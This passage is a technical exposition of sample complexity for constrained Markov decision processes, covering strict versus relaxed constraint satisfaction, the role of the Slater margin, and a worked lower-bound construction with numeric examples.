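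This time π* may fail the test, since its true value can be exactly b. By the sensitivity lemma, moving the threshold reduces the reward by at most 2Δλ*. Since λ* is at most about 2H/ζ, the choice of Δ keeps this loss below ε/5. A much larger Δ could reduce the reward too much, while a smaller one would require even more accurate estimates.

The table compares the two versions. The last two rows are for the robot, with a required uptime of 8, a margin of 2 and ε = 0.1.

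| | Relaxed feasibility | Strict feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| New threshold b′ | b − 3ε/8 | b + εζ/(40H) |
| Cap U on the dual variable | 6.4H/ε | 8H/ζ |
| Allowed error in the mixture's constraint value | 3ε/8 | εζ/(50H) |
| Total samples, up to logarithms | SAH³/ε² | SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) |
| Dual iterations T, up to constants | H⁴/ε⁴ | H⁶/(ε²ζ⁴) |
| Robot: new threshold | 7.9625 | 8.0005 |
| Robot: allowed error in uptime | 0.0375 | 0.0004 |

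In the strict rate, SA is the number of state-action pairs the learner has to sample, and H³ comes from the variance of the value estimates, as in an unconstrained problem. Because the bound on the dual variable is H/ζ, the estimates must be accurate to order εζ/H. The number of samples grows with the inverse square of this accuracy, which gives the remaining factor of H²/(ε²ζ²).

The strict rate also follows from the relaxed one. Suppose the relaxed version is run with a threshold of b + ε₀ and a tolerance of ε₀. The returned policy misses b + ε₀ by at most ε₀, so it satisfies the original constraint exactly. Raising the threshold reduces the best achievable reward by at most ε₀H/ζ, and the relaxed version loses at most another ε₀. Since ζ is never larger than H, choosing ε₀ = εζ/(2H) keeps the total loss to at most ε. Substituting ε₀ for ε in the relaxed rate SAH³/ε² gives 4SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²).

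This algorithm therefore achieves exact satisfaction in the same way as approximate satisfaction, but with a tolerance smaller by a factor of 2H/ζ. For the robot, this factor is 10. If the margin were 0.1, the factor would be 200 and the sample bound would be 400 times larger. Vaswani and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can avoid this growth in the worst case.

### More computation as well as more data

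The number of dual iterations, T, grows faster than the number of samples as the margin ζ shrinks. To solve the empirical CMDP to within ε_opt, the algorithm needs about U²H²/ε_opt² iterations. Under strict feasibility, U is of order H/ζ and ε_opt is of order εζ/H, so T is of order H⁶/(ε²ζ⁴). Halving the margin therefore multiplies the samples by 4 and the iterations by 16. Two of the four powers of 1/ζ come from the wider range of λ, and two from the smaller ε_opt. Wei and colleagues get the same count for long-run average rewards, 1/(ε²ζ⁴), which is H⁶/(ε²ζ⁴) in normalized units.

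Under relaxed feasibility, T is of order H⁴/ε⁴ whatever the margin ζ is. For a fixed ζ and small enough ε, this is larger than the T required under strict feasibility, even though the relaxed version uses fewer samples. The relaxed version always allows for a dual variable as large as H/ε, even when the margin is large.

These iteration counts are upper bounds for one way of updating λ, so less computation may suffice. Vaswani and colleagues note that other updates would also work if their average error shrinks as T grows. A linear program could also solve the empirical CMDP directly, without any dual iterations. However, the argument about altered models applies to policies that are optimal for some ordinary decision problem, and the linear program's solution may not be such a policy. Vaswani and colleagues say that a bound growing with S²A is available for arbitrary CMDP planners under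 relaxed feasibility, but they leave open whether such planners can achieve the SA rate.

### When the margin is unknown

The parameter settings for relaxed feasibility do not depend on ζ, so only the strict version requires its value. Since ζ is the largest achievable constraint value minus b, Vaswani and colleagues estimate it by solving an unconstrained Markov decision process with c as the reward.

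The accuracy the estimate needs depends on ζ, which is unknown. The learner therefore starts with a guess of H and halves it each round. In each round it takes enough samples to estimate the largest constraint value to within the current guess, and it stops once the estimate is below b by at least nine times that guess. For the robot, whose true margin is 2, the guesses are 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25, 0.625, 0.3125 and 0.156. The learner can't stop at 0.3125, because the estimated margin would have to be at least 2.81 and it can't exceed 2.3125. At 0.156 the estimated margin has to be only 1.41 and is at least 1.84, so the learner stops. The final estimate is within 8% of the true margin.

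Each round takes about four times as many samples as the one before, so the last round accounts for most of the total, which is about SAH³/ζ². The strict rate is (H/ε)² times this total. If ε is 1% of H, estimating the margin adds about 0.01% to the number of samples, ignoring constants and logarithms.

The learner should avoid overestimating ζ, since that would make the cap on λ too small and the shift Δ too large. The stopping rule guarantees that the true margin is at least 8/9 of the estimate, so the learner can use 8/9 of the estimate as ζ. Buckley and colleagues point out that any positive lower bound on the margin works in place of ζ. The number of samples then depends on that bound, and a bound ten times too small increases it a hundredfold.

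The same procedure can also detect an infeasible constraint. Its stopping rule uses the estimate's distance from b in either direction, and if the estimate is below b by nine times the current guess, no policy satisfies the constraint. The procedure is guaranteed to stop unless the best achievable constraint value is exactly b.

### Why an earlier bound contained the margin

The bound of Bai and colleagues under relaxed feasibility has an unnecessary factor of 1/φ², where φ is their normalized margin, because of how their algorithm uses its samples.

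The algorithm doesn't estimate the transition probabilities. In each iteration it draws one state and action, observes one transition, and uses it to adjust an occupancy measure and two sets of dual variables. One set belongs to the constraints, and the other belongs to the balance conditions that every occupancy measure has to satisfy. Their allowed ranges extend to 4/φ and, for small φ, to about 4/((1−γ)φ). Every iteration uses a fresh and noisy sample, and the error bound grows with these ranges. For a single constraint, the remaining error after T samples is of order

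√(SA/T)/((1−γ)φ)

up to logarithms, and bringing it down to ε takes a number of samples proportional to 1/φ². The dual variable of Vaswani and colleagues can have a wide range too, but all its updates share the same samples.

Bai and colleagues get zero violation by tightening each constraint by a small κ, and they get the relaxed guarantee by setting κ to zero. Their rate is the same in both cases, but strict feasibility requires more samples than relaxed feasibility by a factor of 1/φ², where φ is the margin. Their method therefore uses more samples than necessary for relaxed feasibility, while their bound for strict feasibility already has the right dependence on the margin.

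Their guarantee is also weaker in one respect, because it ensures only that the returned policy's constraint value is high enough on average over repeated runs of the algorithm. Some runs may return a policy that violates the constraint, as long as other runs make up for it. Vaswani and colleagues guarantee that a single run succeeds with high probability.

Bai and colleagues tested their algorithm on a queue with one server and room for five customers. At each step, the agent chose the probabilities that the server would finish with a customer and that a new one would arrive, subject to one constraint on each choice. In 200 simulations of 100,000 iterations, with φ set to 0.2, a positive κ kept the average constraint values above zero and left the reward about the same as with κ = 0. Their formula gives a κ below 0.01 here, so the tightening was slight. The experiment supports tightening,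 but it used only one value of φ, so it can't show how performance changes as φ shrinks.

Before Vaswani and colleagues, HasanzadeZonuzy, Kalathil and Shakkottai (2021) had already proved a relaxed-feasibility bound that does not contain the margin ζ, in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. Their bound, which Buckley and colleagues include in a comparison, is of order S²A/((1−γ)³ε²). It has an extra factor of S and holds only for small ε. With 100 states and γ = 0.9, ε has to be below about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 10. Vaswani and colleagues removed the extra S and extended the result to every ε up to H.

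### Several constraints

Buckley and colleagues extend the algorithm to d constraints, with a separate dual variable for each. Their margin is the largest amount by which a single policy can clear all the thresholds. The extended algorithm needs dSA/((1−γ)³ε²) samples under relaxed feasibility, again with no dependence on the margin, and d³SA/((1−γ)⁵ε²ζ²) under strict feasibility.

The cubic growth is probably not necessary. The rounded dual variables now form a d-dimensional grid whose size grows exponentially with d. The logarithm of that size contributes a factor of d to both bounds, and Buckley and colleagues attribute the remaining d² to the same grid. They suspect it is avoidable, because the bound of Bai and colleagues grows only in proportion to d. The previous section gives another reason to think so. When Buckley and colleagues move all the thresholds, they allow for a loss of 2dΔ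 times a single dual variable, as if all the dual variables could reach their maximums at once. But the sum of the dual variables is at most H/ζ, so that loss doesn't need the factor of d.

### Learning without a simulator

An online learner has to reach a state by acting in the environment before it can sample from it, whereas a generative model lets it sample any state directly. Liu and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on online CMDPs, show that the margin plays the same role in both settings. Their learner acts in episodes of H steps from a fixed starting state and must keep its expected total cost at or below b. Up to logarithmic factors, it needs SAH³/ε² episodes for relaxed feasibility and SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) for strict feasibility. Each episode contains H transitions, so relaxed feasibility takes SAH⁴/ε² transitions in total. This is one factor of H more than in the discounted problem, because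 the transition probabilities may differ at each of the H steps and the learner has to estimate all of them.

The algorithm extends the method for generative models in two ways. To encourage exploration, it raises the estimated reward and lowers the estimated cost of actions it has rarely tried. It also recomputes its estimated model only when the number of visits to some state and action at some step has doubled, and then uses only the data collected since the last update. This limits the number of different models the proof must cover. In each episode, the learner runs the dual iterations on the current model and follows the resulting mixture. At the end, it returns a mixture of the policies from all K episodes.

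The constraint is now a cap on cost, so raising b loosens it. For relaxed feasibility, the learner plans with b + ε/2. With a generative model, lowering the threshold kept π* feasible in the planning problem and bounded the dual variable. Here the lowered cost estimates already keep π* feasible with high probability, but the shift still limits the dual variable to order H/ε, so the number of dual iterations does not depend on ζ. With enough iterations, the average loss per episode is of order √(SAH³/K), which falls below ε after about SAH³/ε² episodes.

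For strict feasibility the learner plans with b − Δ, where Δ = ζε/(2H). Liu and colleagues bound the resulting loss of reward without using a dual variable. They mix the best policy with the safest one, giving the safest a weight of Δ/ζ. The safest policy is ζ below the cap, so the mixture is at least Δ below it, and it loses at most HΔ/ζ in reward, which is ε/2. For the returned policy to satisfy the original constraint, the average estimation error has to be smaller than Δ. Leaving out constants and logarithms, this means

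√(SAH³/K) ≤ ζε/(2H)

and solving for K gives 4SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²).

As written, the algorithm repeats all its dual iterations in every episode. Strict feasibility takes about H⁶/(ε²ζ⁴) iterations per episode, so the total computation grows like 1/ζ⁶. An implementation could do much less computation by reusing its solution until the estimated model changes, which happens only about SAH log K times.

The strict guarantee applies to the policy the learner returns at the end. The policies it follows while learning may violate the constraint, and Liu and colleagues let low-cost episodes cancel out high-cost ones when they add up the violations. A learner could exceed the cap in many early episodes, stay below it later, and still return a mixture that satisfies the constraint exactly.

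## The lower bound for strict feasibility, step by step

The best known algorithm for strict feasibility needs a number of samples that grows like 1/ζ² as the Slater margin ζ shrinks. Vaswani and colleagues proved that every algorithm needs that many on some problems. The proof uses a large family of problems that produce almost the same data but require different policies. With too few samples, an algorithm can't distinguish between these problems, so it fails on at least one of them.

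### The statement

The theorem concerns (ε, δ)-sound algorithms, which achieve strict feasibility with probability at least 1 − δ. There are constants γ₀, ε₀ and δ₀ such that, for every discount factor γ between γ₀ and 1, every ε below ε₀ and every δ below δ₀, any sound algorithm needs

Ω( SA ln(1/(4δ)) / ((1−γ)⁵ε²ζ²) )

samples from the generative model in the worst case. The symbol Ω means "at least a constant multiple of".

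The constant γ₀ is above 1 − 1/log S, so the effective horizon H = 1/(1−γ) must exceed log S, which is about 7 for a thousand states. The constant ε₀ is at most H times the smaller of 1 and γH/ζ. Since ζ never exceeds H, this upper bound is between γH and H, which is close to the largest possible reward. But ε₀ could be smaller, and Vaswani and colleagues don't compute it or δ₀, so we know that the theorem holds for small enough ε and δ but not how small they must be.

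### The hard problems

Each problem contains S + 1 copies of a small building block, which the proof calls a gadget. A gadget starts at a fork, where the agent chooses between a loop and an exit:

- In the loop, the agent earns a reward of 1 and a constraint reward of u at every step. Each action keeps the agent in the loop with some probability p and otherwise sends it to a dead end that pays nothing.
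- The exit pays no reward, but it pays a constraint reward at every step forever, with a discounted total of b + ζ.

The loop has A actions, each with its own p, in every gadget except gadget 0, where it has only one action. Vaswani and colleagues adapted the loop from *How Does an Approximate Model Help in Reinforcement Learning?* (2019) and added the exit and the constraint rewards.

The agent starts at the root of a binary tree and moves left or right at each level, deterministically, to reach the gadget it chooses. With S + 1 = 2^m gadgets, this takes about m steps, and all later rewards are multiplied by γ^(m+3) in the paper's notation. This is why the theorem needs a horizon longer than log S. For 1,024 gadgets and γ = 0.99, the factor is about 0.88, which affects only the constant in the bound. The construction scales up the constraint rewards to cancel this factor, and the formulas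 below omit it. With the tree and the four states in each gadget, the problem has about 6S states rather than S, which also affects only the constant.

An agent that keeps taking an action with staying probability p spends 1/(1−γp) discounted steps in the loop. Its total reward is the same number, since each step gives a reward of 1. The proof uses three staying probabilities, q₀ < q₁ < q₂, with loop lengths L₀, L₁ and L₂. It sets u so that the shortest loop has a constraint value of b − x, where x is of order ζ. The longer loops have values of b − x + e₁ and b − x + e₂, both still below b. The exit is therefore the safest choice, and the Slater margin is exactly ζ in every problem of the family.

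The family has SA + 1 members:

- In the null problem M₀, gadget 0 has staying probability q₁, and every action in every other loop has q₀.
- In the alternative M_{i,a}, action a in loop i has staying probability q₂, and everything else is the same as in M₀.

Gadget 0 has the longest loop in M₀, but the pair (i, a) has a longer one in M_{i,a}. The learner may know the layout, the threshold, the margin and even the values of q₀, q₁ and q₂. It only has to find out whether one of the SA pairs is better than the rest, and if so, which one.

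### How far apart the loops are

The spacing depends on the quantity

ε′ = ε(1−γ)ζ = εζ/H

which is much smaller than ε when the margin is small. The baseline q₀ satisfies 1 − γq₀ = c₁(1−γ) for a constant c₁ above 1, so the shortest loop has length H/c₁. The other two probabilities exceed q₀ by constant multiples of (1−γq₀)²ε′/γ. Loop length changes with q at a rate of γ/(1−γq)², so these increases lengthen the loop by amounts of order ε′.

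For example, let γ = 0.99, so H = 100, and let ε = 0.1, ζ = x = 0.5 and b = 40.5. Then ε′ = 0.0005. With c₁ = 2, the shortest loop has length 50, and with u = 0.8, its constraint value is 40. The exit has a constraint value of 41. Let the loop lengths be 0.01 apart, which is 20ε′.

| Staying probability | Loop length (reward) | Constraint value | Best reward using only this loop and an exit |
|---|---|---|---|
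| q₀ = 0.989899 | 50.00 | 40.000 | 25.000 |
| q₁ = 0.989903 | 50.01 | 40.008 | 25.207 |
| q₂ = 0.989907 | 50.02 | 40.016 | 25.417 |

Without the constraint, the learner could ignore these differences, because the loops yield 50.00, 50.01 and 50.02, all within ε = 0.1 of the best. With the constraint taken into account, the gaps are about 0.21 (last column), more than twice ε.

### Solving the linear program

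The last column comes from the linear program over occupancy measures, which is very small for these problems. In M₀, let f₀ be the probability that the policy enters the loop in gadget 0, and let f be the total probability that it enters any other loop. Otherwise it takes an exit. The program is

maximize f₀L₁ + fL₀

subject to f₀(b − x + e₁) + f(b − x) + (1 − f₀ − f)(b + ζ) ≥ b

and the constraint simplifies to

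f₀(ζ + x − e₁) + f(ζ + x) ≤ ζ.

The margin ζ works like a budget. A policy that always exits exceeds the threshold by ζ, and entering a loop uses up some of this surplus. The loop in gadget 0 earns more than the others and also uses less of the budget, so the best policy spends the whole budget there:

f₀ = ζ/(ζ + x − e₁), with reward V*(M₀) = ζL₁/(ζ + x − e₁).

In M_{i,a} the pair (i, a) has the advantage instead. The best policy takes the loop in gadget i with probability ζ/(ζ + x − e₂) and earns

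V*(M_{i,a}) = ζL₂/(ζ + x − e₂).

In the example, the best policy enters the loop with probability 0.5/0.992 = 0.5040 in M₀ and 0.5/0.984 = 0.5081 in M_{i,a}.

The same calculation covers policies that use several loops. A policy that uses 30% of the budget on one loop earns 30% of that loop's entry in the last column. Its total reward is therefore a weighted average of the entries, or less if it leaves part of the budget unused.

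### How a difference of ε′ becomes a difference of ε

Replacing a q₀ loop with a q₁ loop raises the best reward from 25.000 to 25.207. Only 0.005 of the increase comes from the extra reward in the loop, since the policy enters it about half the time and gains 0.01 when it does. The other 0.202 comes from entering the loop more often. The q₁ loop misses the threshold by slightly less, so the constraint lets the policy enter it with probability 0.504 instead of 0.5, and each entry is worth 50.

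If a loop's constraint value rises by a small amount e, the policy can enter the loop more often, by about eζ/(ζ + x)². When x = ζ, this increase is e/(4ζ), and the reward rises by eL₀/(4ζ). Since L₀ is a constant fraction of H, the increase in reward is of order eH/ζ = e/((1−γ)ζ). If e is of order ε′ = εζ/H, the increase in reward is of order ε.

This is the same mechanism as in the two-armed example, but here the unknown quantity is a transition probability, which the learner can find out only by sampling.

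### Turning the algorithm into a test

Let E be the event that the returned policy spends at least half of the budget ζ on gadget 0. A sound algorithm has to behave very differently in the two kinds of problem:

- In M₀, a policy outside E spends more than half of the budget on loops worth at most 25.000, or leaves it unspent. It earns less than the midpoint of 25.000 and 25.207, so it loses more than 0.103. This exceeds ε, so E must have probability at least 1 − δ.
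- In M_{i,a}, a policy in E earns at most the midpoint of 25.207 and 25.417, and loses at least 0.105. This also exceeds ε, so E can have probability at most δ.

We can therefore run a sound algorithm and use the policy it returns to decide between M₀ and M_{i,a}, with an error probability of at most δ in either case. So the algorithm must collect at least as much data as it takes to tell the two problems apart with that error probability.

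A learner without enough data could always use gadget 0. This would satisfy the constraint in every problem of the family, but would lose 0.21 in M_{i,a}. The learner could instead bet on the pair (i, a) and enter that loop with probability 0.5081. This policy would be the best one in M_{i,a}, but its constraint value in M₀ is 40.492, which violates the constraint by 0.008.

### How many samples the test needs

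The problems M₀ and M_{i,a} differ only in the transitions of one pair, so only samples of that pair help to tell them apart. Suppose the algorithm samples the pair N times and the agent stays in the loop K times. The likelihood ratio is the probability of these results in M_{i,a} divided by their probability in M₀:

(q₂/q₀)^K × ((1−q₂)/(1−q₀))^(N−K)

Write α for q₂ − q₀. When α is small, the logarithm of the ratio is approximately

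α(K − Nq₀)/(q₀(1−q₀)) − Nα²/(2q₀(1−q₀))

If M₀ is the true problem and N is fixed, K has mean Nq₀ and standard deviation √(Nq₀(1−q₀)). Let k = Nα²/(q₀(1−q₀)). The log-likelihood ratio of M_{i,a} to M₀ then has a mean of about −k/2 and a standard deviation of about √k. With k = 1, even data one standard deviation less favorable to M_{i,a} than average are still about a fifth as likely under M_{i,a} as under M₀. To rule out M_{i,a} with error probability δ, the learner needs a likelihood ratio of about δ, so k has to be of order log(1/δ).

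It remains to convert k into a number of samples. The difference α is of order (1−γ)²ε′ and 1 − q₀ is of order 1 − γ, so N has to be of order

log(1/δ) × (1−γ)/((1−γ)⁴ε′²) = log(1/δ)/((1−γ)³ε′²)

The third power of the horizon comes from the loop. An error in q causes an error in the loop's length that is larger by a factor of order H², but the sampling error in q is only of order 1/√(HN) because transitions out of the loop are rare. The error in the length is therefore of order √(H³/N). *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Azar, Munos and Kappen, 2012) introduced such self-loops to prove a lower bound of order SA log(SA/δ)/((1−γ)³ε²) for estimating the optimal values in unconstrained problems. Earlier constructions had given only the second power of the horizon. The constrained bound has the same form, with ε′ in place of ε.

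In the example, α is about 0.000008, and k reaches 1 after about 153 million samples of a single pair. By then, a q₂ loop has kept the agent about 1,240 more times on average than a q₀ loop would, which is about one standard deviation of the count. An unconstrained problem with reward gaps of 0.2 could use loops of length 50.0, 50.2 and 50.4, and k would reach 1 after about 390,000 samples. With the constraint, the test needs about 400 times as many samples.

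### The contradiction

The estimate above treats N as fixed, but a real algorithm can decide while it samples whether to continue. *How Does an Approximate Model Help in Reinforcement Learning?* writes out the argument for this case, and Vaswani and colleagues cite it for the same step. Let

t* = c log(1/(4δ))/((1−γ)³ε′²)

for a small constant c, and suppose that in M₀ a sound algorithm samples the pair (i, a) fewer than t* times on average. Three events are then likely in M₀:

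1. The algorithm samples the pair at most 4t* times. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity exceeds four times its mean with probability at most 1/4, so this event has probability above 3/4.
2. Over the first 4t* samples, the count K never strays from its mean by more than a few standard deviations. Doob's inequality, which limits the largest deviation over a whole sequence, gives this event a probability above 3/4 as well.
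3. The returned policy is in E. Because the algorithm is sound, this has probability at least 1 − δ, which is also above 3/4.

All three events happen together with probability above 1/4, and when they do, the likelihood ratio is above 4δ, provided c is small enough. The outcomes in which they all happen therefore have total probability above 4δ × 1/4 = δ in M_{i,a}, and in each of these outcomes the returned policy is in E. But a sound algorithm returns a policy in E with probability at most δ in M_{i,a}. The assumption was therefore false, and the algorithm samples the pair at least t* times on average.

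The argument applies to each of the SA pairs, and in every case it counts the samples that the algorithm takes in M₀. The counts therefore add up:

expected samples in M₀ ≥ SA·t* = c·SA log(1/(4δ))/((1−γ)³ε′²) = c·SA log(1/(4δ))/((1−γ)⁵ε²ζ²)

The last step substitutes ε(1−γ)ζ for ε′. Two of the five horizon factors and the whole dependence on ζ come from this substitution.

The algorithm needs all these samples in the null problem, even though its first guess, gadget 0, would have been right. It has to check every other pair because any of them could have been better. With 1,023 gadgets besides gadget 0 and 10 actions in each, bringing k to 1 for every pair would take about 1.6 trillion samples.

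### Two details that need repair

The event E differs from the one Vaswani and colleagues use. Their event is that the policy enters the loop in gadget 0 with probability at least ζ/(ζ + x − e₁/2), which is 0.5020 in the example. They assert that a sound algorithm returns such a policy in M₀ with probability at least 1 − δ, but this doesn't follow. A policy can enter that loop with probability 0.5 and use the rest of its budget on other loops, which it then enters with probability 0.004. This policy satisfies the constraint and loses less than 0.002 in reward, far below the tolerance of 0.1. A sound algorithm could return it every time, and their event would never happen.

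Lowering the cutoff to half of the budget helps, as long as neighboring entries in the last column differ by more than 2ε. The loops then have to be farther apart by a constant factor, but the rate stays the same. Changing the constants doesn't help, because a policy just short of the original cutoff loses only an amount of order ε²(1−γ).

Vaswani and colleagues also allow K to deviate from its mean by an amount proportional to √N, where N is the number of samples the algorithm chooses to take. An algorithm could stop when the deviation happens to be unusually large for that N, and Doob's inequality doesn't exclude this. *How Does an Approximate Model Help in Reinforcement Learning?* instead uses a fixed limit based on the maximum number of samples, 4t*, which avoids the problem. Substituting this limit also leaves the rate unchanged.

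### Where strictness matters

Now suppose the learner may violate the constraint by up to ε. The likelihood calculation doesn't change, since it depends only on the transition probabilities. But the claim that a policy relying on gadget 0 can't be good enough in M_{i,a} no longer holds.

In the example, the relaxed standard accepts any constraint value of at least 40.4. A learner could pick any loop without looking at any data, enter it with probability 0.55 and otherwise exit. Its constraint value would be at least 0.55 × 40 + 0.45 × 41 = 40.45, and its reward would be at least 27.5. This is more than the best reward that exact satisfaction allows in any of the problems, so the learner would succeed in all of them with zero samples. (Other problems still require SAH³/ε² samples under relaxed feasibility.)

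Even a much smaller violation makes the argument fail. In M_{i,a}, a policy that uses only gadget 0 must earn 25.317 to be within ε of the best. It can do this by entering the loop with probability 0.5062, which violates the constraint by about 0.0022, or about a fiftieth of ε. The learner then no longer has to find out which problem it is in.

The construction can be adapted to a fixed tolerance τ, as long as τ is well below ζ. Violating the constraint by τ raises the reward by an amount of order τH/ζ, so the loops must be far enough apart for the gaps to exceed both this amount and ε. This requires a spacing of order τ + ε′, which makes the number of samples per pair of order H³/(τ + ε′)², times the logarithm. If τ is much smaller than ε′ = εζ/H, the bound is the same as for exact satisfaction. Once τ is larger than ε′, the margin has little effect on the bound. In the example, ε′ is 0.0005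 on a threshold of 40.5, so the 1/ζ² growth applies only to a learner that must meet the threshold almost exactly.

The reward requirement is just as necessary, because a learner that only had to satisfy the constraint could always take an exit and would need no data either. The bound comes from requiring a policy that is both near-optimal and free of constraint violation.

### What the proof leaves unspecified

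The proof leaves about a dozen constants unspecified. Vaswani and colleagues require only that suitable values exist for the lengths and spacing of the loops, the shortfall x and the constant in t*. The theorem therefore describes how the number of samples grows but does not give a number for a particular problem. In the example, H³/ε′² is 4 trillion, but k reaches 1 after 153 million samples, about 26,000 times fewer.

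*How Does an Approximate Model Help in Reinforcement Learning?* proves its unconstrained version of the bound with a constant of 5 × 10⁻⁷ when δ is below 1/40. For γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, this gives a lower bound of 0.16 samples per pair, whereas the relaxed upper bound in the previous section came to about 32 billion for a similar problem. The two bounds grow in the same way despite this gap.

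The proof also requires the threshold b to be a constant fraction of H, a condition missing from the theorem. Each extra step in a loop raises the constraint value by u, which is roughly b divided by the loop length. If b is much smaller than H, u is small, and differences in loop length hardly affect the constraint. The loop lengths then have to differ by about H/b times as much to keep the same gaps in reward, which makes the loops easier to tell apart and weakens the bound by a factor of about (H/b)². With H = 100 and b = 10, the construction gives a bound about 100 times smaller than the theorem's formula. A different construction might give a stronger bound for small thresholds.

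### The exponent is exact

For thresholds of order H, the lower bound has the same powers of S, A, 1/(1−γ), 1/ε and 1/ζ as the same authors' upper bound for their algorithm. The optimal dependence on ζ is therefore 1/ζ², up to logarithmic factors. No algorithm's sample complexity can grow like 1/ζ^1.9 with everything else fixed, because it would fall below the lower bound for small enough ζ. Reducing the margin in the example from 0.5 to 0.05 requires loops ten times closer together, and the number of samples at which k reaches 1 rises from 153 million to about 15 billion per pair. Knowing the margin in advance doesn't help, since it is the same in every problem of the family.

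The theorem is about the hardest problems with a given margin, and others with the same margin may be much easier. In M₀, the dual variable λ* is about 50. If the warehouse robot's owner requires an uptime of 9.5, the robot's problem has the same margin of 0.5, but its λ* is only 0.6, so small errors in the constraint value do little harm.

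## Average reward, linear features, online access and fixed datasets

The proof that strict feasibility requires a sample size proportional to 1/ζ² covers discounted problems with finitely many states and a simulator. The same growth is unavoidable for long-run average rewards, linear features and agents that have to explore, although some other part of the rate remains open in each of these settings. The main published rates for learning from a fixed dataset omit the margin ζ, but the simulator result implies that it must affect the rate there too.

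### Average reward without a horizon

The operator of a machine that runs for years may care about its average performance rather than a discounted total. Wei and colleagues study this case. Without discounting there is no effective horizon, so the difficulty of a problem has to depend on something else. Wei and colleagues use two quantities, each of which has to hold for every deterministic policy:

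- The transient time B bounds the expected number of steps before the agent reaches the states that it will keep returning to forever.
- The bias span H measures how much the starting state matters. The bias of a state is the expected total by which the rewards collected from there exceed the long-run average, and the span is the gap between the largest and smallest bias. H bounds this gap for both the reward and the constraint reward. (In this setting H does not mean the effective horizon.)

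For example, if the warehouse robot always moves fast, it works for 9 steps on average and then stays broken, so B is 9. Its long-run uptime is zero whether it starts out working or broken. But a robot that starts out working gets 9 steps of uptime on average before it breaks, and one that starts out broken gets none, so the bias span is also 9.

The robot example also shows why Wei and colleagues let the agent draw one deterministic policy at the start and keep it. In the discounted problem, the owner could just as well have the robot move fast with probability 1/4 at every step. Over unlimited time, that robot is certain to break, so its average uptime is zero. If the owner instead makes one random choice at the start, with probability 0.8 of telling the robot to move slowly forever, the expected average uptime is 0.8.

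The algorithm replaces the average-reward problem with a discounted one whose discount factor γ is very close to 1, then applies the primal-dual method. This changes a policy's value by at most (1−γ)H. Under relaxed feasibility, Wei and colleagues set 1−γ to ε/(16(B+H)). Under strict feasibility, all errors must be smaller than a fraction of εζ, so 1−γ is εζ/(128(B+H)). With B+H = 20 and ε = ζ = 0.1, the effective horizon is 3,200 steps in the relaxed case and 256,000 in the strict case.

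Longer horizons usually require more data. With the general variance bound for discounted problems, these settings would lead to rates of order SA(B+H)/ε³ and SA(B+H)/(ε³ζ³). Wei and colleagues avoid the extra factors by assuming a variance condition. Take the standard deviation of the next state's value at each step and add these up over a discounted run. In general the sum can be of order (1−γ)^(−1/2)/(1−γ), and the condition requires it to be at most of order √(B+H)/(1−γ). Informally, chance events may affect the return only as much as they would over B+H steps. The rates are then

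SA(B+H)/ε² for relaxed feasibility and

SA(B+H)/(ε²ζ²) for strict feasibility,

up to logarithms. According to Wei and colleagues, the relaxed rate is also the near-optimal one for unconstrained average-reward problems. They assume the variance condition rather than derive it, but they check that it holds in the hard problems behind their lower bounds. These problems therefore belong to the class that the upper bounds cover.

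### A lower bound built from unreliable machines

The main lower bound uses problems in which the agent can reach any state from any other. Each problem resembles a hall with about S/4 machines. The agent walks through a tree of corridors to a machine, picks one of its settings and runs it. The machine yields a reward of 1 and a constraint reward of 1 per step while it works, and nothing while it is broken. A repair takes D steps on average, whatever the setting.

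The settings differ only in how often the machine breaks. Under the standard setting, it breaks with probability 1/D per step, so it works half of the time. The other settings are slightly worse and keep a machine working for a fraction 1/2 − d of the time, where d = 2εζ, except that one setting of one machine may be slightly better, with a fraction of 1/2 + d.

The agent can also go to a safe state, which yields no reward but has a constraint value of 1/2 + 2ζ. The threshold is 1/2 + ζ, so the margin is ζ. No machine reaches the threshold, so the agent has to mix a machine with the safe state. If the machine works for a fraction h of the time, the agent can choose it with probability at most ζ/(1/2 + 2ζ − h). The table gives the results for D = 100, ε = 0.05 and ζ = 0.01.

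| Setting | Breakdown probability | Time working | Largest probability of choosing the machine | Best reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | 0.01004 | 0.499 | 0.476 | 0.238 |
| Standard | 0.01000 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| Better | 0.00996 | 0.501 | 0.526 | 0.264 |

The better setting keeps the machine working only 0.1 percentage points more of the time than the standard one, but it raises the best reward by 0.014. Most of the increase comes from being able to choose the machine more often, as with the loops in the discounted proof.

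To find the better setting, the learner must distinguish a breakdown probability of 0.00996 from one of 0.01004. N samples contain about N/D breakdowns, so the relative error of the estimated probability is about √(D/N). The relative difference between the two probabilities is about 16εζ, so the learner needs N to be of order D/(ε²ζ²).

Wei and colleagues express this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much evidence an average sample provides for one hypothesis over another. Here the divergence is of order ε²ζ²/D per sample, and in the example it is about 3.2 × 10⁻⁷. A test that is right three times out of four under either hypothesis needs a total divergence of at least 0.55, which takes about 1.7 million samples of a single setting. With a margin of 0.1 instead of 0.01, it would need about 17,000 samples.

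The bound also holds for adaptive algorithms, which decide what to sample next from what they have already seen. Suppose that no setting is better than the standard one, and consider how the returned policy divides its probability among the machines and their settings. At most one of the nonstandard settings can get more than two thirds of it. With M candidates, at least half of them therefore get that much with probability at most 2/M, which is below 1/4 when M is large. But if one of these candidates were the better setting, a successful algorithm would have to give it more than two thirds with probability at least 3/4. The algorithm's behavior can change this much only if it samples that candidate about D/(ε²ζ²) times on average. This is true of at least half of the candidates, however the algorithm divides its effort among them. Since M is of order SA and the bias span is of order D,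 the total is at least of order

SAH/(ε²ζ²).

### What balanced sampling adds

Wei and colleagues derive a separate bound for the transient time B from a problem with six useful states. In one of these states, most actions make the agent wait B steps on average before it moves permanently to a state with reward 1 or a state with reward 0. The probability of reaching the reward-1 state is 1/2 − εζ for most of these actions and may be 1/2 + εζ for one of them. Only one sample in B shows an outcome, so the divergence between the two cases is of order ε²ζ²/B per sample, and the learner needs about B/(ε²ζ²) samples of that action.

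The other S − 6 states are dummies that the agent can never reach. A learner that ignored them would take at most about AB/(ε²ζ²) samples from the waiting state. The bound of SAB/(ε²ζ²) holds only for balanced algorithms, which sample every state and action equally often, and the factor S comes from the samples they take from the dummies. The algorithm of Wei and colleagues is balanced, so the bound applies to it, but the bound does not rule out an unbalanced algorithm that needs fewer samples.

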